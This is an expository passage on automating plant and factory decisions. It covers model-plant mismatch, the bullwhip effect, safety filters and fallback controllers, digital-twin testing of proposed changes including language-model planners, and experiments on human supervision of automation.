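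This model fails a condition called model adequacy, which requires the model's optimum to coincide with the plant's for at least one set of parameter values. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) notes that updating parameters doesn't guarantee this when the model's structure is wrong. Plant measurements can reveal the error, however. According to *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015), the two-step method settles where the measured gradients, the slopes of the real profit, are not zero. In the example, profit at u = 6 is still rising by 8 per unit of u.

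Modifier adaptation, which *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces to work by Roberts in 1978, uses this slope. At each round it maximises

model profit(u) + λ·u, where λ = plant slope − model slope at the current setpoint

The corrected model then has the same slope as the plant at that point. In the example, the setpoint moves from 6 to 8, 9 and 9.5, and the profit rises from 84 to 96, 99 and 99.75. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) stresses that the method corrects the optimisation problem and doesn't learn a better model. The method corrects the plant's limits in a similar way, by adding the measured gap between the predicted and actual values.

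The warehouse rule applies here too, with the distance to the best setpoint in place of the surplus. The gain is the curvature of the plant's profit divided by the curvature of the model's. Here that is 2/4, so the distance halves each time. If the plant's curvature were more than twice the model's, the setpoint would overshoot by more each round. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) explains that blending each new correction with the previous ones can help to steady the setpoint. Blending doesn't help if the model's profit curves upwards where the plant's curves downwards, because the corrected model then has a minimum at the plant's peak.

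Measuring the slopes requires someone to change the plant's setpoints. With five setpoints and a four-hour wait for the plant to settle after each change, one full set of slopes takes 20 hours. Small trial changes are lost in the measurement noise, while large ones reduce production. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues call estimating the slopes the method's biggest burden.

### Good predictions, bad decisions

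Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested whether a flexible model trained on plenty of data would do better than the crude one in the example above. They used a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues, and that has one clear profit maximum. They trained 20 neural networks in each of six ways, on data that covered the whole range in which the optimiser could choose. Some networks only filled in the unknown reaction rates inside known mass balances, while others had to learn the whole reactor.

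The predictions from networks trained on concentrations looked good, but they led the optimiser to many different setpoints, most of them wrong. Errors on new data were about 1.5 to 2.2% of the average concentration for networks of the first kind and about 5% for the others, and all 20 networks in a group gave nearly the same predictions. The worst loss of profit was just over 30% with the mass balances and over 50% without them. Only the networks trained directly on reaction rates, which a real plant can't normally measure, reliably found the right optimum. When Dake and colleagues used those networks as the starting point for training on concentrations, the training usually moved them away from that optimum.

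For comparison, equations of the correct form lost only 1.3% of profit when fitted to about 0.25% of the data with 1% noise, so the form of the model mattered far more than the amount of data.

These are worst cases from one simulated process, and a plant with a flatter optimum would lose less by missing it. Dow, a chemical company, funded the work and employs one of the three researchers. Still, the conditions were easier than a real plant's, and the measures that failed here are the ones people would normally use to decide whether to trust these models. The 20 networks recommended different setpoints, so comparing those setpoints would probably have helped.

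Checking results in the plant is safer still. An optimiser can take a small step, compare the measured profit with the forecast, and take a larger step next time only if the two agree. Engineers call the permitted area around the current setpoint a trust region, and del Rio Chanona and colleagues use one in their version of modifier adaptation. A person could also make this comparison, since one decision every few hours leaves enough time.

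### Orders that swing more than demand

The warehouse had a fixed target, but many companies change theirs whenever their forecast changes, which adds another way to overreact. Managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and the orders reaching the company fluctuated more. They called this the bullwhip effect.

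Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how large it has to be for one retailer and one manufacturer. Each period the retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last p periods, then orders enough to raise the stock to L times that forecast, where L is the delivery time. Leaving out the safety stock, the order is

q(t) = (1 + L/p)·D(t−1) − (L/p)·D(t−p−1)

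where D is customer demand. With a delivery time of 2 and a four-period average, this is 1.5 times the latest demand minus half the demand that has just dropped out of the average. If demand is steady at 100 and jumps once to 120, the retailer orders 130, and four periods later only 90. If demand in each period is independent of the others, the variance of the orders is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of demand. The general result is

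Var(q)/Var(D) ≥ 1 + (2L/p + 2L²/p²)·(1 − ρ^p)

The researchers' book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, sets out the formula's assumptions. Demand follows D(t) = μ + ρ·D(t−1) + ε(t), where ρ lies between −1 and 1 and the shocks ε are independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, with constant variance. The delivery time is fixed, and the retailer orders up to the target every period and can return excess stock free of charge. Free returns are unrealistic, but simulations indicated that this assumption makes little difference. Without safety stock, the two sides of the formula are equal, and safety stock that depends on recent forecast errors can only add to the swings. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, derives the formula as an equality by a slightly different method.

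Michna and Nielsen (2013) found in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect* that two more amplifying terms appear if the retailer must forecast delivery times as well as demand. Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017) extend this to demand that is correlated over time in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*. A longer delivery time amplifies only some patterns of demand, and *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process* (2010) gives the condition under which it does.

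Automation can accidentally make the effect much worse. Suppose a company forecasts weekly, with a two-week delivery time and a four-week average, and then installs software that updates daily. If the software averages over 28 days, the bound is still 2.5. But if someone leaves the setting at four periods, which are now days, L is 14 and p is 4. The bound then rises to 32.5, because the software multiplies the noise in a four-day average by a 14-day delivery time.

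A person following the same rule as the software would produce the same amplification. Chen and colleagues note that the amplification disappears if the retailer keeps the target fixed, because each order then replaces what customers bought. A fixed target is also the better policy when demand is independent from one period to the next, since recent sales don't help predict future ones. When demand does shift, a fixed target responds too late, so somebody has to judge whether a change in sales is random variation or a real shift in demand.

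### Learning from a plant the model already controls

A model that acts on a plant also changes the records from which engineers later retrain it. In the warehouse, suppose that software always corrects exactly 1.2 times the current deviation, and that someone fits the equation

x(k+1) = a·x(k) − b·u(k)

to the records, where u is the correction. In reality both a and b are 1. But every deviation in the records is −0.2 times the last, so any pair with a − 1.2b = −0.2 fits perfectly. One such pair is a = −0.2 and b = 0, which would mean that corrections have no effect and surpluses vanish by themselves. An optimiser that used this model would save the cost of correcting, and a surplus of 100 would then stay at 100. Ten more years of the same records would not reveal the mistake.

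The remedy is to vary the corrections slightly at random, so that the records show how different corrections affect the same surplus. Engineers call this excitation. It makes control slightly worse now in order to improve the model for later, and balancing the two is called dual control. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues describe predictive controllers and modifier-adaptation schemes that deliberately add this variation. Dake and colleagues expect the failures in their study to get worse when training data come from a closed loop with too little variation.

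Maintenance has a similar problem. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail and a fitter replaces it in time, the records show an alarm but no failure. A model retrained on many such cases will treat the warning signs as harmless. The plant has to record the replacement too, and somebody should examine the old bearing, because its wear shows whether the alarm was right.

Advisory mode gives more varied data than automatic mode, since people turn down some recommendations and the records show what happened next. But people don't turn down recommendations at random. If fitters ignore alarms mainly on machines they know to be sound, the ignored alarms will look more harmless than alarms in general.

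### Schedules that keep changing

*MPC book 2nd edition 3rd printing* treats rescheduling as a feedback problem because new measurements keep changing the decision. Rescheduling can therefore overreact too, which production planners call nervousness.

Suppose a scheduler runs every hour and compares two job sequences that are equally good. Its estimate of the gain from switching has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If it switches whenever the estimate is positive, it will switch about half the time, or about four times in an eight-hour shift. If each switch also needs 20 minutes of set-up that the estimate leaves out, the shop loses about 80 minutes a shift with no gain. Running the scheduler every 15 minutes would be worse, because it would interrupt some set-ups before they finished.

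Like the cars that book their routes, the scheduler can require a minimum gain before it switches. If the minimum is 20 minutes, the random error triggers a switch in about 2.3% of runs, or once in five or six shifts. This minimum works like the penalty on Δu in model predictive control. A company can also freeze the next two hours of the schedule unless a machine breaks down, so that workers can fetch tools and material for jobs that won't change before they return. If the schedule changes too often, they may start doing jobs in their own order, and then the scheduler's data about the shop will be wrong.

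### What the technical remedies guarantee

Engineers have several ways to restrain a model that acts by itself. Each gives a different guarantee, which holds only under certain assumptions.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size or rate of moves | The inputs can travel only so far in a given time | The limit applies to every command, whatever the model calculates |
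| Minimum interval between changes | Each correction takes the previous one into account | The interval is at least as long as the delay |
| Penalty on uncertain moves | Nothing by itself, though risky moves become rarer | The estimated uncertainty is large where the model is wrong |
| Safety filter | The process stays within its limits | Model errors stay within an assumed bound, and a safe plan exists at the start |
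| Fallback controller | The deviation stays bounded after the switch | The switch comes early enough, and the sensors and actuators still work |

A move limit gives people more time to respond to a fault, but it doesn't make a loop stable. If no correction may exceed 30 units in the delayed warehouse with a gain of 1.2, the swings no longer grow, but the stock keeps moving between about 30 units above target and 30 below. The limit is most useful when somebody will notice the fault soon. If a setpoint can move by only half a degree every ten minutes, an error that operators find within an hour will have moved it by three degrees at most.

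It may be better for people to set such limits than to approve single moves. *Adaptive Tuning of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications* (Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which operators choose only a few numbers, which set how much the inputs and the objective may change between iterations, and software tunes the rest. The method worked better than standard manual tuning in simulations of a stirred reactor and of a gas lift, which injects gas to raise oil from a well.

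A minimum interval between corrections steadies the stock in the warehouse with delayed figures. If the rule corrects only every second period, the stock figure reflects the previous correction by the time of the next one, and the stock goes 100, −20, −20, 4, 4. However, a new disturbance may go uncorrected for an extra period.

An uncertainty penalty lowers the forecast profit of moves about which the model is unsure. Suppose that one setpoint is forecast to earn 100, give or take 20, and another 96, give or take 2. If the optimiser subtracts the margin of error, they score 80 and 94, and it chooses the second. If it adds the margin instead, they score 120 and 98, and it tries the first to learn more about it. Both methods depend on an accurate margin. In the vinyl acetate study, a penalty based on the spread of the 20 networks' predictions would have been close to zero, although their setpoints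 were badly wrong.

Research on learning-based control tries to turn such precautions into proofs. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, review the field and start from a property called input-to-state stability:

size of x(k) ≤ β(size of x(0), k) + γ(largest w so far)

Here x is the deviation from target and w combines model errors and outside disturbances. The term β shrinks to zero with time, and γ grows with the largest error. A loop with this property settles into a band around the target whose width depends on how large the model's errors can be. In the warehouse without delay, at a gain of 1.2, errors of up to 10 units per period leave the stock within 12.5 units of the target in the long run. The proof assumes the 10-unit limit, so if the true errors reach 40 units, the band is four times as wide.

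A stable loop can still cross a safety limit on its way to the target, and a process that is within its limits now may already be unable to stay there. For example, a reactor one degree below its maximum may be heating so fast that no valve movement can stop it in time. A predictive safety filter addresses this by checking each command before it reaches the plant. It searches for a backup plan that starts with the learning controller's proposed command, stays within every limit for the next T steps, and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the command through unchanged; otherwise, it sends the closest command that has one.

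If the model is exact, once the process has a backup plan, it will always have one. If the model is imperfect, engineers tighten the limits to leave room for the largest error they expect. Schoellig and colleagues also describe filters that compute the complete set of safe states beforehand. These filters are fast to use, but the effort of computing the set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which rules them out for most large plants.

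The word "safe" also covers weaker guarantees. Some methods limit only the expected total of violations, which still allows an occasional serious one. Others keep the process within its limits with a stated probability, which is only as reliable as the assumptions about the data. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for controllers that learn by trial and error without a model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly fills that gap with a filter that learns without an explicit model and a condition for proving it safe. The filter did well on benchmark tasks, but the proof doesn't yet cover uncertainty in the system, and the filter has yet to be tested on real equipment.

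A fallback controller reduces the need to trust the model. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes a scheme in which any controller, including one that learns, may run the process while the error is small, as long as it respects the input limits. When the error passes a threshold, plain feedback replaces the learning controller until the error is small again. The proof relies on this feedback, so the learning controller needs no guarantee of its own.

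The threshold has to leave the fallback enough time to act. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 80 °C, must not exceed 95 °C, and is heating by 2 °C a minute because of a bad command. If an automatic fallback needs three minutes to stop the rise, it has to take over by 89 °C. If the fallback is an operator who needs ten minutes to notice and understand the problem, and then the same three minutes to stop the rise, the handover would have to start at 69 °C, which is below the normal operating temperature.

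## Simulation studies of testing a change before making it

Move limits and fallback controllers contain a bad command after it reaches the plant. A virtual test can stop the command before then by running the proposed change on a simulation. The test takes time, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the model. In recent trials, it caught some kinds of mistakes and missed others completely.

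### A virtual test of the late batch

In the earlier example, a batch is waiting at 10:00 for machine A, which has either a jammed part (a 30-minute repair) or a failed bearing (a 150-minute repair). The two faults are equally likely. Software proposes moving the batch to machine B, where it would start at 10:30 and finish at 12:50.

The test starts with a copy of the plant's current state, including which job is on each machine, how far along it is, what is waiting and which tools are in place. The simulation runs both the present plan and the proposed one from this copy. Both runs are needed to tell how much of the forecast lateness comes from the change.

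Both plans also have to face the same random events. For each pair of runs, the software draws one repair time for A, one delivery time for the raw material and so on, and uses these values in both plans. The saving in pair i is

d(i) = finishing time under the present plan − finishing time under the proposed plan

After n pairs, the 95% interval for the average saving is roughly

average of d ± 1.96·s/√n

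where s is the standard deviation of the savings. Suppose that 100 pairs happen to split evenly between the two faults. Fifty of them save 100 minutes and fifty lose 20, so the average saving is 40 minutes and the standard deviation is 60. The interval is 40 ± 1.96·60/10, or about 28 to 52 minutes.

Using the same random events in both plans saves a lot of computing. Suppose late material and slow crews shift each plan's finishing time by a random amount with a standard deviation of 80 minutes. The shift cancels out of the difference if both plans get the same one, but if each gets its own, the standard deviation of the difference rises to √(60² + 80² + 80²), or about 128 minutes, and the interval widens to about 15 to 65 minutes. Restoring the original width would take about 456 pairs.

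The interval describes the average saving over many such delays, and no single run in this example saves close to 40 minutes. With 10,000 pairs, the interval would shrink to about 39 to 41 minutes, but half of the moves would still lose 20 minutes. It is therefore better to compare the whole distributions. If a lorry leaves at 13:00 and nothing else goes wrong, a batch on B always catches it, while a batch that waits for A misses it half the time. For that customer, moving is a better choice than the average suggests.

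No saving can justify breaking a hard limit, such as the longest time a reactive mixture may stand in a vessel. The software has to check these limits at every moment of every run. Even if none of the 100 runs breaks a limit, the true violation rate may still be close to 3%. If the rate is r, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − r)^100, which falls below 5% only when r is above about 3%. At that rate, a plant that makes 40 such moves a week would average more than one violation a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, so simulation is a poor substitute for a protective system that makes the violation impossible.

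Each minute spent on these runs delays the move by a minute. *Digital Twin-based Smart Manufacturing* (Fu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for production lines that runs about 400 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating the four and a half hours from 10:00 to 14:30 takes about 40 seconds, so 200 runs would take two and a quarter hours on one processor and less than three minutes on 50.

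As with a plan awaiting approval, the software has to check the plant again before it sends the command. If another job started on B at 10:02, the test result no longer applies. But some reading in a plant is always changing, so discarding a result after any change would mean discarding every result. Engineers therefore have to list beforehand the facts each kind of result depends on. Here, A must still be out of action, B must still be free, and the raw material must not yet be in a vessel.

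### Testing the rule instead of each command

A controller that moves a cooling valve every second cannot run 200 simulations before each move. Engineers can instead test the rule that generates its commands before the controller goes live, using simulations that begin from many different states. After that, the software only has to check each command against the hard limits.

Grumbach and Görlitz usefully separate approving a plan from approving the rules that generate plans. In their synthetic factory, putting cost ahead of finishing time made the plan cheaper but much slower. A virtual test that scored the new plan by its own objective would have shown a clear improvement. To test a rule change, engineers have to run the old and new rules on the same set of days and score both on measures that the change can't redefine.

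Grumbach and Görlitz also tested whether a language model can change such rules correctly. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, worked between the planner and the scheduling algorithm. It handled eight requests, such as adding a rule, changing an objective or comparing what-if cases, each three times from a fresh start. It made the requested changes in all 24 sessions, and the saved models and schedules passed independent checks. In a separate test, a coding agent added new objectives or hard constraints to the scheduler six times, and all six additions also passed.

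These are a company's results for its own system in a small invented factory. They suggest that software can now change a scheduling rule as instructed, at least on that scale. Somebody responsible for the plant's objectives still has to judge whether the instruction was wise.

### What can go wrong without a test

A change that looks harmless on one machine can cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose a batch is moved to vessel B because the machine list shows, correctly, that B is free. The batch has to heat up at 10:30, when another vessel is also heating. Each vessel needs six tonnes of steam an hour, but the boiler supplies only ten in total, so both batches heat too slowly. A simulation that includes the boiler would reveal the conflict.

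It may also be impossible to get from the old state to the new one, even if both states are fine. Suppose two machines each hold one workpiece, there is nowhere else to put either one down, and a new schedule swaps the workpieces. The schedule is valid, but neither workpiece can move until the other has left.

Setpoints can have the same problem. Suppose a reactor is running at 80 °C, and increasing both its feed and its cooling would eventually return it to that temperature. The extra feed starts heating it by 4 °C a minute immediately, but the extra cooling takes four minutes to arrive. By then the reactor has reached 96 °C, one degree above its limit. The steady-state models that real-time optimisation uses can't show this peak. Simulating the transition would show it, and would also show that starting the cooling first avoids it.

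A change made without a test may also lack a plan for undoing it. ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, an article in the Finnish electronics press, reports the views of Timo Lindfors, who runs the networks business of Advania, an IT supplier that sells services in this market. He says that AI must be able to present a plan for reversing a change to an industrial network before it may make that change by itself. In many critical environments, a second specialist already has to check changes that people make, and he wants comparable control over AI. Lindfors knew of no Finnish industrial site where AI changes the network without human approval. A network setting is usually easier to restore than a half-filled reactor, so his rule probably matters even more for changes to the process itself.

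A virtual test can reveal a better plan if it also simulates reversing the move. Suppose the fitter starts setting up B at 10:00, but the batch's raw material stays in storage until 10:30. If A turns out to have only a jammed part, it will be running again by then, and the batch can go to A and finish at 12:30. The move then causes no delay when a part has jammed and still saves 100 minutes when the bearing has failed. The average saving rises from 40 minutes to 50, although some of the work on B is wasted.

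### Line reconfiguration and the step to real machines

Fu and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Hitachi, which funded the work, designed a system that rearranges a production line when a worker or machine slows down. Cameras and light sensors record when each product enters and leaves a station. Robots send a message when they start and finish a task, and people press a button. If a station stays slower than its usual range for long enough and delays the whole line, the software looks for other ways to divide the work. Neighbouring stations can take over some of the slow station's tasks, or an extra worker or robot can join the line. A simulation then evaluates the best options.

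Setting the threshold involves the same compromise as setting the minimum gain that keeps a schedule from changing too often. Workers also affect the measurement, because one who forgets to press the button could appear slow.

In a case study of a battery production line with two disturbances, Fu and colleagues report that the new allocations prevented drops in throughput of 26% and 63%. If the slowest station sets the pace, these drops correspond to that station taking about 1.35 and 2.7 times as long as the old bottleneck. For a line with 51 operations and 40 available workers, robots and machines, finding a plan took 0.03 seconds on average, much less time than testing it.

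The avoided drops can only come from the model, since they describe what would have happened without the change. Fu and colleagues class their work as covering a real factory, but that alone doesn't mean anyone rearranged a running line based on the software's output. They leave floor space, workers' experience and tool changes for later work. Until the model includes these, an allocation could pass the test even if the extra robot doesn't fit or the neighbouring worker has never done the task.

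The clearest case of a tested plan reaching physical machines is on a much smaller scale. *A Model-Based Approach to Automated Digital Twin Generation in Manufacturing* (Alexopoulos, Bompotas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for a demonstration line of miniature industrial machines, which has a robotic arm, an automated warehouse, a punching machine and a line with milling and drilling stations. An engineer describes the equipment in a standard format, and software builds a three-dimensional simulation from the description, with virtual copies of the controllers. A language model then turns a request, such as stamping a part before milling and drilling it, into a formal sequence of steps.

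In this approval-mode system, a process engineer watches the simulation and either asks for corrections or approves the sequence. After approval, the software that ran the virtual machines sends the same commands to the real ones. This removes one source of error, because nobody has to rewrite the tested plan for the factory floor.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tried two processes and report that the simpler one needed fewer corrections. They used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now superseded, and expected difficulty with lines of dozens of connected machines. They describe the validation as successful but give no measurements of how closely the physical line followed the simulation, which would show whether the virtual test could be trusted.

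### Checking what a language model proposes

Language models make it easier to request a change, but they also add a new source of mistakes. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, sets out a general design for connecting them to a plant. The digital twin gives the language model a description of the plant's current state and a set of functions it may call. Software breaks a user's task into steps, finds a service for each step and assigns equipment to it. Xia reports that most planned tasks in the prototypes could run and that the commands were largely correct. The design depends on precise digital descriptions of the plant and still needs people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

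*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) records failures in more detail. Its system covers four lines on which robots sort surgical instruments, entirely in simulation. An operator types a request, and a language model turns it into structured requirements. The software generates three candidate plans, simulates them, discards those that break a limit and recommends the best of the rest. The operator then accepts the recommendation, revises the request or cancels.

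The researchers acted as the operators. Of 28 test cases, 18 went as specified, counting correct refusals as successes. Three of ten requests for a change ran through all their steps without manual correction. The system stopped seven of eight deliberately invalid inputs. It accepted the other, a throughput target for a line numbered −2, and that case ended only when the test script cancelled it.

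The simulation was useful when a request was clear but impossible to meet, which checking the request's form could not have revealed. When an operator asked for at least 120 instruments an hour on every line, all three candidates fell short, and the system recommended none of them.

The simulation did not detect when the language model had misunderstood the request. One operator asked for everything except scissors to be handled first, and the model turned this into a first-come, first-served rule. The simulation followed that rule exactly, so it reported no deviation. The plan failed later because its throughput was too low, but on a faster line the error would have reached the recommendation. All 12 structured outputs that the researchers checked had the right format, but 13 of 27 cases failed the check of meaning. A virtual test therefore needs a separate check of the simulated plan against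 the operator's original words. The operator is well placed to do this because they know what the request meant.

Four records reached the final human review, and all four passed. This is weak evidence that the review works, since the researchers were the reviewers and two of the records came from the same simulation run. The researchers also found errors in their automatic scoring, which had passed four cases they later judged to be failures and failed three correct ones.

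The procedure also omits some steps of the late-batch test. It simulates each candidate plan once and compares the result with a target, but doesn't simulate the present plan for comparison. In one case the minimum was 90 instruments an hour and the recommended plan reached 91.6. If the real line's output varies by a few instruments an hour, one run can't show how often the plan would miss the minimum.

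Simulating took 164 seconds on average, and the whole process took about ten minutes. Those ten minutes would use up a quarter of the 40 minutes that moving the late batch saves. Ko and Lin therefore recommend their system for changes that leave time to simulate them first.

### When the model passes its own test

The interval of 28 to 52 minutes accounts only for the randomness inside the model. If setting up B really takes 60 minutes instead of the 30 the model assumes, the average saving is 10 minutes, far outside the interval. More runs of the same simulation would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

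Choosing the best of several plans makes this worse. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. On average, the plan that looks best will seem about 15 minutes better than it is, because the search picks the plan with the most favourable error. A virtual test that uses the same model as the search will repeat that error. A separately built model is a better check, since it is less likely to be wrong about the same plan in the same way. Another check is to change the doubtful figures, such as the set-up time, and see whether the plan still comes out best. This takes less work and is often nearly as useful.

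Ko and Lin similarly warn that safeguards in series can all accept the same false result if they rely on the same biased simulation. Additional checks based on that simulation therefore add little assurance.

The model may also leave out details, which can make a change look better than it is even when nothing unusual happens. Grumbach and Görlitz mention a machine that is free while the technician who prepares it is not, and a finished part that can't move on until an inspector releases it. In the late-batch example, a simulation that didn't include staff availability would start setting up B at 10:00 even if the only fitter were busy until 11:00. Grumbach and Görlitz also cite a 2025 study by Terbrack and Claus, in which adding set-ups and due dates to a scheduling model reduced the energy savings a plant could achieve.

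### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

A faulty sensor is harder to catch because it can corrupt the data used by both the controller and the virtual test. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports on an experiment that the research institute RISE ran with a simulated sawmill. AI agents monitored a kiln that dries timber, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. A humidity sensor then gradually began to give false readings. None of the tested AI models identified the fault, and no alarm went off, although the simulated timber was damaged.

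The magazine names neither the models nor the number of runs, so the result doesn't show how any particular model would perform. The result may also depend on the tools and information the agents had. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent's tools determine how good and how dangerous it can be. RISE is working on adding descriptions to plant data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are plausible there. A reading of 50 degrees may be normal in a kiln but indicate a serious fault in a cooling system.

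Such descriptions would help with an implausible reading, but a slow drift can stay plausible for a long time. Suppose a kiln should stay at 60% humidity, and its sensor overstates the humidity by another half a percentage point each day. The controller keeps adjusting the vents to hold the reading at 60%, so the display doesn't reveal the fault. After ten days the air is really at 55%, and the timber dries too fast and may crack.

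A digital twin that uses this sensor's data also starts at 60%. It forecasts 60% after the proposed change, and the sensor reads 60% once the change is made. The change passes both the virtual test and the later comparison with the plant.

A second humidity sensor, the weight of a sample board or the position of the vents could reveal the drift, because none of them depends on the faulty reading being right. The vents, for example, would be open wider than usual. But if the software keeps adjusting the twin to fit the data, it may account for the open vents by raising the twin's estimate of how much water the timber is giving off, and then the vent position no longer reveals the drift either.

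The RISE simulation could expose the failure because it calculated the timber's real condition separately from the sensor reading. Engineers can use the same idea in a virtual test by rerunning the proposed change with one important sensor at a time reading too high, then too low. With 20 sensors, that takes 40 extra runs for each set of random events. If a small sensor error would ruin the product, the plant needs a second measurement before it lets the model act.

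### Real controllers and live data

Some faults lie in the connection between the model and the equipment. Suppose the software sends a setpoint of 80 °C, but the controller reads the number as 80% of a 0–200 °C range and heats the reactor towards 160 °C. An ordinary simulation would miss this fault because it would treat the number as 80 °C.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a simulated plant, which receives the controller's output signals and sends back artificial sensor readings. The test also shows whether the controller finishes its calculations in time and what it does if the connection fails. The virtual controllers that Alexopoulos and colleagues use can test the control program, but not the physical device and its wiring.

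The real controller runs at its normal speed, so the simulated plant has to run in real time. Testing 100 eight-hour shifts would take 800 hours, or more than a month of continuous running. Engineers use these tests only for a few situations, such as a lost signal or a stuck valve, and use faster simulations to estimate how often things go wrong.

Another option is to connect the software to live plant data and record its commands without sending them, while people continue to run the plant. The test covers real noise, missing readings and events that nobody thought to simulate, and a bad command does no harm. After each delay, engineers can compare the forecast repair time with the actual one.

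The recorded commands are harder to judge. If the planner leaves the late batch on machine A, the records show how long the repair took but not how long the batch would have taken on B. They show both only when the planner moves the batch, and those delays may not be typical.

The records can also make a sound controller seem to overcorrect. In the warehouse with a surplus of 100 units and no delay in the figures, a rule with a gain of 1.2 proposes removing 120. If the staff do nothing for three periods, it makes the same proposal three times, for a total of 360 units. If it had been in control, it would have removed 120 and then returned 24. The records also can't rule out swings like those in the warehouse with late stock figures, because swings arise only when the software's corrections affect its next readings.

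Only live control can test that feedback in the real plant. Lindfors expects companies to start with tasks whose possible harm they can contain, and to widen the limits as the system proves reliable. At a plant with 40 short delays a week, two and a half weeks of small, reversible moves would give 100 results to compare with the forecasts. If five of those moves were wrong, the true error rate would probably be no higher than about 11%. That is well below the 19% at which a person's approval became worthwhile in the delay example, but 100 moves are far too few to rule out a rare disaster.

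## Experiments with people who approve or supervise automatic systems

The 19% threshold in the delay example is based on guesses that a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong proposals and rejects 10% of the good ones. Experiments can't establish one correct pair of figures, but they indicate when a reviewer improves on the model's decisions and when the reviewer makes them worse. People also fail in different ways at approving single decisions and at supervising an automatic system.

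### The cases that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. Operators need more skill for these tasks than for ordinary work, but they no longer do the ordinary work that kept them skilled.

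The plant with 40 short delays a week has 2,080 a year. If four planners share them equally, each handles 520. If software resolves 99% of them, each planner handles only the delays that the software couldn't solve, about five a year.

Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. The sense of how much to correct, and when, fades without use. An operator who has only watched the plant for a year may therefore control it like a beginner, making corrections that are too large for how slowly the process responds. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they have to make unusual corrections while out of practice.

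Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Most of those operators must have retired by now.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator then has no way to check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

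Her paper is an argument from earlier studies and plant experience, with no new measurements. Later experiments tested parts of it.

### From analysing to deciding

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that software can take over into four stages. Software can do each stage fully, partly or not at all. For the batch that is waiting for machine A, the stages look like this:

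| Stage | The late batch | Digital shadow | Advisory mode | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read the state of both machines | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysing it | Forecast both finishing times | Software | Software | Software |
| Deciding | Choose machine B | Person | Software proposes, person decides | Software |
| Acting | Reassign the batch | Person | Person | Software |

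Onnasch and colleagues used these stages in a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex plant, but they still call the selection of studies reasonable. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

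More automation helped in routine operation, with an average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments. It hurt when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, with an average of −0.34 over nine experiments. People's awareness of what was going on also fell as automation increased (−0.29 over 11 experiments). Their reported workload mostly fell, but it clearly rose in two of 12 experiments.

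The loss was largest where automation moved from analysing information to deciding what to do. For the six experiments that compared conditions on both sides of that step, tau was +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also measures how consistently results got worse, not by how much, so a small loss counts the same as a large one if both are statistically significant.

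A likely explanation is that people who choose an action have to look at the state of the system and think about it, so they are better prepared when the automation stops. Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a manual takeover is a serious concern. If a fallback controller can bring the process to a safe state on its own, a plant has less reason to give up the gain in routine performance to keep its operators prepared.

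### People who make the final decision

A planner who approves or rejects each proposal never has to take over a running process, so the breakdown results are of little use for understanding that job. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is more relevant. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as in advisory mode.

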